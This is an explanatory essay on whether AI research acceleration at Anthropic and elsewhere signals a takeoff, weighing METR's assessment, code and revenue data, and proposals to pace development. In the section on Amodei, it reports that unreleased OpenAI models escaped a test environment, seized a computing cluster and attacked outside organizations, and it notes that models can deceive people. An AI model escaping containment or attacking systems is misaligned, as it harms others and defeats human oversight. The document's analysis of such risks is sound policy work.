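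METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This matters for takeoff because a shortage of chips for experiments is one of the main reasons to expect the feedback loop to stall. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

One reason to take the assessment seriously is that it seems to have surprised the people who made it. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People may not look very hard for other explanations when a result matches their expectations, but that is less of a worry here.

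### Did Anthropic commission the report?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, says Anthropic commissioned METR's assessment. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, confirm that Anthropic invited METR to carry it out. But METR is funded by donations and says it took no payment from Anthropic. The word "commissioned" is fair in the sense that Anthropic asked for the study, but it could mislead readers into thinking Anthropic paid for it.

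METR accepted free tokens, the units AI companies use to measure model usage, and spent most of them on analyzing the data. METR discloses on its website that AI companies it has worked with provide access and tokens. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

METR's dependence on access is probably a bigger problem than the tokens. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data and redact anything that wasn't already public. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. This might lead it to hold back, though its criticisms of Anthropic in the same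 month were fairly blunt.

Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio reports that it planned the sale for that same month and was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors might well pay more for a company whose product improves itself, so Anthropic had a financial reason to welcome a finding of rapid acceleration. It also had other interests, since Amodei was already calling on the industry to slow down and the company's last public estimate of the speedup had been lower than METR's.

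The redactions limit what outsiders can conclude more than anything else does. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

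Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a precise account of how a company doubled its rate of progress would help its competitors. But METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and didn't endorse the redactions. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let someone other than METR check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

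Even full disclosure might not settle the question. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain what to conclude from it.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report estimating that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two.

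METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. The public statement was therefore accurate for that indicator, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

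Whether Anthropic has reached a factor of two matters because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models. Since July 2026, the policy has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, Anthropic meets it under two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research.
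- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic told investors in its stock offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has.

Cotra's reading seems reasonable, but it isn't certain because METR and Anthropic use different baselines. METR compares current progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, a period that may have been slow for Anthropic. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest rate the company had previously sustained. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, twice the average is only 1.67 times the policy's baseline. However, Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling, even if it hasn't observed one. The condition about AI is also easy to satisfy if METR is even roughly right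 that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

This was METR's second disagreement with Anthropic about this subject in six months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and said it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

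### Can people tell how much AI helps them?

METR had a particular reason to distrust surveys. In early 2025, it ran a trial with open-source software developers that randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but their tasks took about 20% longer with it.

The slowdown result is out of date. Some of the developers had little experience with AI tools, and the tools have improved enormously since then. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data on how AI speeds up software developers, as part of METR's work on better ways to measure the acceleration of AI research. Such trials also get harder to run as AI improves, because they require people to do some of their work without it and fewer people will want to.

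The developers' misjudgment of their own speed remains relevant. They reported that AI had sped them up when it had actually slowed them down. Watching an AI write code may make the work feel easier without making it faster, and people rarely do the same task twice to compare.

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger effects. In the spring of 2026, their average estimate was that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, asked what question Anthropic had put to staff and how long they had spent answering it. Redwood wanted Anthropic either to say that the survey meant little or to give its own estimate and define precisely what it was estimating.

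By October the figure was about 12. It came from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If Anthropic's employees were overestimating by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, a reported 4 would mean an actual 2.8, and a reported 12 would mean about 8. There is no good reason to think the error has stayed the same size, but an error of that size would still leave a large effect.

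AI may also speed up researchers' own work much more than it speeds up progress in the models. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. Cotra calculates that researchers would have to work perhaps ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. So the Slack polls and METR's estimate could both be about right.

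### What does eight times as much code mean?

Code is easier to count than productivity. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged, or accepted into its software. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the share was less than 5% before the preview release of Claude Code. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

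The 80% figure is almost no evidence about speed. If Claude wrote the same code people would have written, in the same time, its share could rise to 100% without research getting any faster. The eightfold increase is more informative, but coding is only part of a researcher's job.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much more researchers get done if they produce eight times as much code. Kwa gave this as a personal view, with which others at METR disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the value of their work depends equally on code and on everything else they do:

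value = code^½ × other work^½

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. That may be wrong, because more code isn't much use to someone who has run out of ideas to test. But Kwa found that the answer barely changes if code is assumed to be somewhat better or worse at replacing other work. If extra code were nearly useless, sensible researchers would have spent the time they saved on something else instead of writing eight times as much code. In the extreme case, where research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double output. Researchers used to spend half their time coding, so freeing that time would let them do twice as much of everything else, which would require twice as much code.

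Either the extra code is quite valuable, or Anthropic's researchers are writing a lot of code they don't need. Kwa rules out the second possibility by assuming that people spend their time where it helps research most. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because writing code with AI is fun, managers can easily count code, and some of the code goes into products that earn money without advancing research.

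AI also tends to write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. In the 2025 trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. The table shows how much this could matter. Its last column uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb that research speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' speed if compute stays fixed.

| What the new code is like | Increase in useful code | Researchers' speed | Speed of research overall |
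| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI uses 1.83 times as many lines | 4.4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the rest is nearly worthless | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |

The last row follows an objection that Nate Rush made to a draft of Kwa's analysis. Kwa thinks researchers' speed has probably more than doubled, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times their earlier speed.

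Long-winded code doesn't explain the most recent growth very well. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It reached 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after that. The newer models don't seem to write much wordier code than the ones they replaced, so most of the later increase must come from something else. Unneeded code is harder to rule out, because writing it becomes more tempting as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's estimate could also be too low, because it ignores any help that AI gives with planning experiments, reading results or writing.

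The range in the table is consistent with what Anthropic said in April, when it described its acceleration as well short of a doubling and concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment. If research was 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast in the spring, METR's estimate for October would be a further increase rather than a sudden break. The two aren't exactly comparable, though, because Kwa's figures are about the speed of research and METR's are about the resulting models, which also benefit from growing training compute.

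Better evidence about code wouldn't be hard to get. Someone could take large samples of human-written and AI-written code, have an AI delete every line that the software doesn't need, and compare how much is left. If this removed most of Anthropic's additional code, a large uplift would be much less plausible.

Anthropic has also published a chart of how much of its research it has automated. Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and found that Claude would be leading internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. These dates agree well with the AI Futures Project's. But the chart is a weak basis for extrapolation, because its levels of automation aren't evenly spaced. Going from helping with research to leading it may be far harder than any earlier step.

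### Why does Google report no speedup?

Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own work and came to a different conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was taking over some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Anthropic may have better coding agents or use them more, or Google's research may depend more on large experiments that AI can't speed up. The difference in findings could also come from measurement. Google assessed itself, while Anthropic let outsiders examine its data, and METR's results show that reasonable assumptions can produce estimates from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Google's researchers may have chosen assumptions like those behind METR's lowest estimate, which would show little acceleration at Anthropic too.

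A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to contradict the report. In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI now helps Google's researchers design, train and debug new models. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next versions of Gemini.

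Kavukcuoglu was using the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Anthropic's definition requires an AI that develops its successor by itself, and Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu didn't claim Google's process runs without people. Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with speeding up releases. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but they were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A company can release variants more often without its best model improving any faster.

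The report and the interview can both be right. If new ideas are getting harder to find, Google may need AI's help just to keep improving at its usual rate. AI would then be a major cause of the gains without speeding them up. Alternatively, Google's progress may have sped up after it wrote the report, or Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting his products. Google could help settle this by giving outsiders the kind of access that METR had at Anthropic.

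## What do deployment and economic data show?

AI could double the pace of research at Anthropic and still do very little for a hospital or a bank. Evidence of its wider effects comes from AI companies' revenue, adoption by firms and workers, employment in particular occupations, and the output and productivity of the whole economy. The table shows roughly what people with each view should expect over the next few years.

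| Data | Normal-technology view | Fast-takeoff view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI companies' revenue | Rapid growth at first, then a slowdown as the easiest customers sign up | Growth of several times a year continues, because each new model can do more |
| Adoption | Many people try AI, but few hours of work depend on it for years | AI companies adopt it at once; other firms may lag |
| Jobs | Tasks change more than the number of jobs, though a few occupations shrink | Small effects until AI can do whole jobs, then large ones |
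| Output and productivity | Small gains for years | Little change until late, then growth far outside the historical range |

The middle column follows Narayanan's comparison with the internet, from a talk based on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Most office work now runs through the internet, but the effect on productivity has been small. The internet destroyed some professions and helped people in most others, and these changes took decades.

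People who expect a fast takeoff make few predictions about the near-term economy, because they expect AI companies to automate their own research first. Revenue is therefore the only row in the table where the two views differ much at this stage.

### Did revenue growth speed up?

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined run rate of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an 8-fold annual rate in early 2026. Epoch AI's figures are similar. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August, a 7.5-fold annual rate.

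Combined growth can appear to accelerate, as it does here, even if no company grows faster. At the start of 2025, Anthropic had a run rate of about $1 billion and OpenAI about $5.5 billion. Anthropic then grew ninefold in a year and OpenAI 3.8-fold. If both had kept those rates in 2026, their combined growth would have risen to about 5.4-fold a year because Anthropic, the faster-growing company, had become a larger part of the total.

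The changing mix explains some, but not most, of the rise to 8. At their 2025 growth rates, OpenAI would have reached about $48 billion by mid-August and Anthropic about $36 billion. But OpenAI had a little over $40 billion, and Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's growth sped up enough to outweigh OpenAI's slowdown.

It didn't last. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives revenue figures from Anthropic's stock offering documents. The last column shows how much revenue would grow in a year at that quarter's growth rate.

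| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the quarter before | Growth if sustained for a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | 48% | 4.7 times |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | 29 times |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 36 times |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 4.6 times |

After two unusually fast quarters, growth returned almost exactly to its late-2025 rate, a possibility that You and Bye had raised in August. They suggested that coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Opus 4.5, and that growth might settle down once customers had caught up. ChatGPT set off a similar burst, in which OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold before growth slowed to threefold in 2024.

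Todd had asked whether Anthropic's revenue would keep growing tenfold a year or slow to OpenAI's three- or fourfold. In the third quarter, both companies grew at rates between those two. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than Anthropic's. Because the two rates were about the same, the split of revenue between the companies no longer affects the growth of their total revenue, which was about 4.7 times a year. That is the same rate as in 2025, so the evidence now favors a real but temporary acceleration.

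Anthropic's latest growth figures are lower still, though erratic. Its run rate rose from a reported $65 billion in July to $81 billion at the end of October, a pace of only 2.4 times a year. But Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calculates that it rose 14% in October alone, which would be almost fivefold growth if sustained for a year. Anthropic bases most of the figure on 28 days of usage, so one good month can change it a lot. Anthropic warns in its filing that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

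Growth can slow even when demand doesn't weaken. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a little of the slowdown. A shortage of chips may matter more. Todd warned in the spring that there wasn't enough computing power to sustain Anthropic's growth, and in the third quarter the company spent heavily on expensive short-term capacity.

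The combined totals are also inexact. When a customer buys AI through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, although the company took in only about $10 billion in the quarter that ended the next day. The $70 billion presumably includes more than accounting revenue, so adding it to Todd's series would show an acceleration that may come entirely from a change of definition.

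### How revenue becomes a forecast

In August, Lifland and colleagues used revenue in one of their three methods to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project starts from the observation that the leading AI company's revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points its score has risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then guess how much revenue the company would have when it first built an Automated Coder, and calculate when its models would be capable enough to earn that much.

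The forecasters used capability as an intermediate step because it need not grow at a constant rate. A shortage of data centers could slow it, and AI that helps with research could speed it up. If capability keeps rising by about 15 points a year, its historical relationship with revenue implies tenfold revenue growth, but the forecasters expected a slowdown and assumed five- to sevenfold growth.

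The table shows how much the two main guesses matter. It starts from Anthropic's $81 billion in October and uses three illustrative thresholds.

| Revenue at the milestone | 10 times a year | 6 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300 billion | 7 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| $1 trillion | 13 months | 17 months | 34 months |
| $3 trillion | 19 months | 24 months | 50 months |

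If revenue grows sixfold a year, a tenfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only 15 months. The growth rate matters more, since slowing from sixfold to 2.4-fold growth a year doubles the wait. If Anthropic's pace since July continues, the revenue method will give much later dates than it did in August.

The method also assumes that the link between capability and revenue stays the same. The AI Futures Project concedes that revenue also depends on other things, such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Recent events give some reason to doubt the assumption. If Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast since October 2025, as METR estimates, the historical relationship implies that revenue should grow about a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year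 earlier. The comparison is imperfect because METR's estimate includes unreleased models, which don't earn anything yet.

### Who is using AI, and how much?

From December 2025 to early May 2026, 17–20% of American businesses were using AI, and 20–23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share had reached a quarter by December. Adoption has therefore been slightly faster than businesses expected, but still gradual.

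Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on whether surveys ask firms or workers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares surveys from late 2025 in which about 18% of firms but 41% of workers used AI. Part of the gap exists because most firms are small and large firms adopt AI sooner. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* gives a figure of 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. People may also use chatbots at work even if their employer hasn't adopted AI.

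In 2026 the share of businesses using AI rose by less than half, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue roughly quadrupled. The likely reason is that existing users are using far more AI. Sacra reports that Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and that about 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of its revenue. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

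Counting users misses most of the change, so the share of working hours that people spend using AI would be a better measure. In the Knight Institute talk, Narayanan cited an early estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. If AI makes those hours 25% more productive, labor productivity rises by 0.125–0.875%. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 8% of working hours to raise productivity by 2%. With fewer hours of use, the benefit per hour would have to be much larger.

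### Has AI taken many jobs?

*Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 corporate layoffs in the United States since May 2023 that companies or others attributed to AI. The average is about 5,000 a month, though October 2026 had only about 1,200. US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month.

Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, points out that the bank hasn't shown how it counts these layoffs. The total could be too high, because companies look better blaming AI than admitting to poor sales. It could also be far too low, because a company that stops hiring can shrink without laying anyone off. Goldman weighs these losses against 319,000 new data center construction jobs. Those jobs come from investment in AI rather than its use, and many will disappear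 if the building stops.

Hiring shows a clearer effect. Faisal also reports that an August study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Goldman sees weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and more recently in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

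Most employers still say AI helps their workers. The Culled Criterion summarizes Census research in which two-thirds of the firms using AI mainly used it to assist people with tasks, and only 2% reported AI-related job cuts. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* finds that AI supplements work about four times as often as it replaces a task.

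Goldman thinks larger job losses from AI are still to come. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that the bank expects one more year in which companies neither hire nor fire many people. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) describes Goldman research suggesting that companies tend to wait for a recession before making the wider cuts that a technology allows. This is plausible, but it means that a strong labor market is weak evidence of what AI could already replace. The next recession would be a better test, although job losses would then also have ordinary explanations.

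### What happened to software engineers?

Software engineering should show the effects of AI before almost any other occupation. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms use it, according to Lichtenberg's Census figures. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. Todd estimated that for some coding tasks, an agent could do for $0.30 what would take a person an hour and cost $30.

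Measured gains outside AI companies are much smaller. METR's newer study of software developers, from early 2026, found that AI made them 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part, and coding agents have improved since. Even so, there is a large gap between writing a piece of code 100 times more cheaply and finishing a whole project sooner.

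Programmers' total output is harder to establish. Goldman finds that output per worker is rising quickly in a few AI-heavy industries while their payrolls shrink, but those industries employ many people besides programmers. Output per worker can also rise when total output doesn't. If a company cuts a tenth of its staff and produces as much as before, its output per worker rises 11%.

The effect on employment depends on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper. If programmers become twice as productive and customers want twice as much software, no jobs disappear. If customers want only 50% more, the industry needs a quarter fewer programmers. The available data don't show how strongly demand has responded.

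Wilkins reports that unemployment among early-career technology workers has risen above the industry average. That fits the idea that AI does the simple tasks companies used to give beginners. But technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which would hurt new graduates too.

So far, companies have automated a great deal of coding without dismissing most of the people who used to do it. This is good evidence for the normal-technology view's distinction between tasks and jobs. Narayanan gives the older example of radiology. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training as radiologists, but forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan sees no particular ability that explains why radiologists have kept their jobs.

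Programmers' continued employment is weaker evidence about the future. The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply that no Automated Coder exists yet, so its members had no reason to expect companies to need few engineers in 2026. A programmer who supervises an agent today may still have a job only because the agent makes mistakes that its successor won't. If employment stays steady for several years after AI can plan, write and check code, the comparison with radiology will be much more convincing.

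### Is AI visible in growth and productivity?

Growth in total output is a poor test of how useful AI already is, because building a data center adds to measured output before anyone uses it, even if the AI it runs turns out to be useless. Growth from the building boom therefore reflects how much companies expect from AI.

Productivity is closer to what the two sides disagree about. The clearest gains so far are in the few AI-heavy industries that Goldman identified, which is too narrow a base to raise national productivity much. If industries that produce a tenth of national output became 10% more productive, productivity in the whole economy would rise by only about 1%. Elsewhere the evidence is thin. Wilkins cites a report by ActivTrak, a workplace analytics company, in which people who used AI at work put in 90 minutes more a day than people who didn't. Busy people may have more reason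 to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates extra work, but it isn't evidence that AI saves time either.

The AI industry is probably still too small to have a large effect on economic growth. AI revenue is around a thousandth of the world economy, according to an estimate by You and Bye. Customers may get far more value than they pay for, but even a benefit several times as large as revenue would be easy to miss among normal fluctuations in growth.

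AI's effect on the economy won't stay easy to miss if revenue keeps growing. You and Bye calculate that if the leading AI companies' revenue tripled every year, it would equal today's entire world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but argue that either growth slows well before then or AI visibly transforms the economy. After three more years of tripling, the two companies' annual revenue would be about $2.8 trillion, or 2–3% of current world output, and it would be strange if national statistics showed no effect.

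### Which figures would separate a gradual path from an early takeoff?

One would expect modest economic effects both if AI is spreading slowly and if a takeoff has begun inside a few laboratories, so another year of ordinary productivity growth would barely change the relative odds of the two. Another tripling of AI revenue wouldn't settle the question either, because it could come from customers making fuller use of existing models.

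The timing of customers' spending would help show where the additional revenue comes from. If spending jumps after each new model and then levels off, progress in AI is driving the growth. If it rises steadily between releases, much of the growth comes from wider adoption and should slow as the market fills up. For the economy as a whole, several years of productivity growth well above 3% a year, roughly the rate of America's best decades, would be hard to explain as ordinary adoption, but that evidence could arrive too late to help anyone prepare for a takeoff.

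The price of computing power could change sooner. Todd argues that it should move toward the value of the work an additional AI can do. In the spring, an H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten AIs at GPT-5's level. A typical US office worker costs about $50 an hour, so the same chip would be worth far more if it ran AI that could replace such workers. The rental price used to fall by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. A temporary chip shortage could also raise the price, so the increase would be evidence that AI's work had become more valuable only if it continued as new supply arrived.

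Chip prices are most informative alongside revenue. If AI is running out of useful work to do, revenue growth should slow while chips become cheap and plentiful. Revenue growth might also slow in a takeoff confined to laboratories, because a company whose AI can do excellent research may prefer to use its chips for that instead of renting them to customers. But then chips would stay scarce, and spending on them would grow faster than revenue.

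In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 47%, while its spending on computing and infrastructure grew by almost 80%, and it paid a premium for capacity at short notice. A company with too few customers would not normally do this, but price cuts or models that cost more to run could also explain why spending grew faster than revenue. The most useful additional figure would be the split of Anthropic's computing power between serving customers and its own research, which the spending figures combine.

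## If AI is transformative, which direction should it take?

Economic data may take years to show whether AI is being adopted gradually or a takeoff has begun, and during 2026 many people in the field stopped waiting for an answer. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for a way to slow AI down if that became necessary. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His post had 170 million views when *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduced it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace three days after Coxon resigned, all within nine hours.

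The debate changed most among people who build AI. Even there, only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams had signed the July letter by the end of its first day, according to a count Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The share was almost 10% at Anthropic, and much higher among senior people. Policy in Washington changed less. In early December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House but that there were still no new laws.

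The direction AI should take involves three questions: how fast to proceed, whether to build AI that replaces people or assists them, and who decides. People can combine the answers in any way. Someone could want rapid progress on assistive AI under strict government control, or a long pause that the companies run themselves.

### How fast should development go?

The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asks the US government only to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down later. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that it doesn't call for anyone to slow down now. The signers' reason is competition, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes as a prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that did so alone would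 fall behind.

The government already had some power over model releases. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another. But holding back a release doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research, which is where a fast takeoff would begin.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilization is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge's safety, it would close immediately. Mowshowitz thinks the softness was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is.

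In September a group of AI pioneers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a white paper. According to *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026), they estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one developer could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. A year of progress might then take weeks. Governments can't design an inspection system in weeks, so before that happens, the group wants mandatory incident reports, independent evaluators and ways to pause certain AI work. They also say an intelligence explosion is far from certain, and that a shortage of chips or slow training runs could prevent it.

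Amodei wants to slow down now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He compares learning about the risks from that period's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how that happens and how to prevent it. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

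Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. AI research was accelerating, and in July unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organizations, including Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of models could take control of computers across the whole internet.

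*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and broader pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most specific of the five, a company would at first have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its future models. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

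The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, all of them highly uncertain:

| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60–90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Anthropic also postponed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued.

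A fixed waiting period has more effect in a faster takeoff. If AI progresses at twice its old rate, a model that is 75 days old is behind by what used to be five months of progress. If ten years of progress fit into six months, it is behind by about four years of progress at the old rate. Skeptics of a fast takeoff might therefore accept a waiting period more readily than other limits, since it would change little if they are right.

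Christiano thinks companies should pause algorithmic progress at the frontier until they can protect their research secrets and their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Otherwise, as Patel summarizes his argument, China could steal the superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A company that saw its models going wrong would then be unable to slow down, because someone else would have the same system. Christiano also doubts that the companies' risk assessments are good enough to show when things start to go wrong, according to quotations in Mowshowitz. He therefore wants companies to pause before that point, while stopping is still relatively easy.

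The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) describes the project's preferred outcome, a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, verify each other's compliance, and reach superintelligence in 2040 after a cautious decade of alignment work. Kokotajlo admitted to Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what he and his co-authors recommend, so it can help show whether the plan would work if adopted, but not whether anyone will adopt it.

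| Proposal | What would slow down | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees' letter | Nothing yet; governments would develop the means | If the need arises |
| AI pioneers' warning | Certain kinds of AI work | If the need arises |
| Amodei | Use of much stronger models in AI research; unsafe training and releases | When Congress passes a law, with some voluntary steps now |
| Christiano | Algorithmic progress at the frontier | Now, until models and research secrets are secure |
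| AI Futures Project | AI research in general | Now, followed by negotiations with China |

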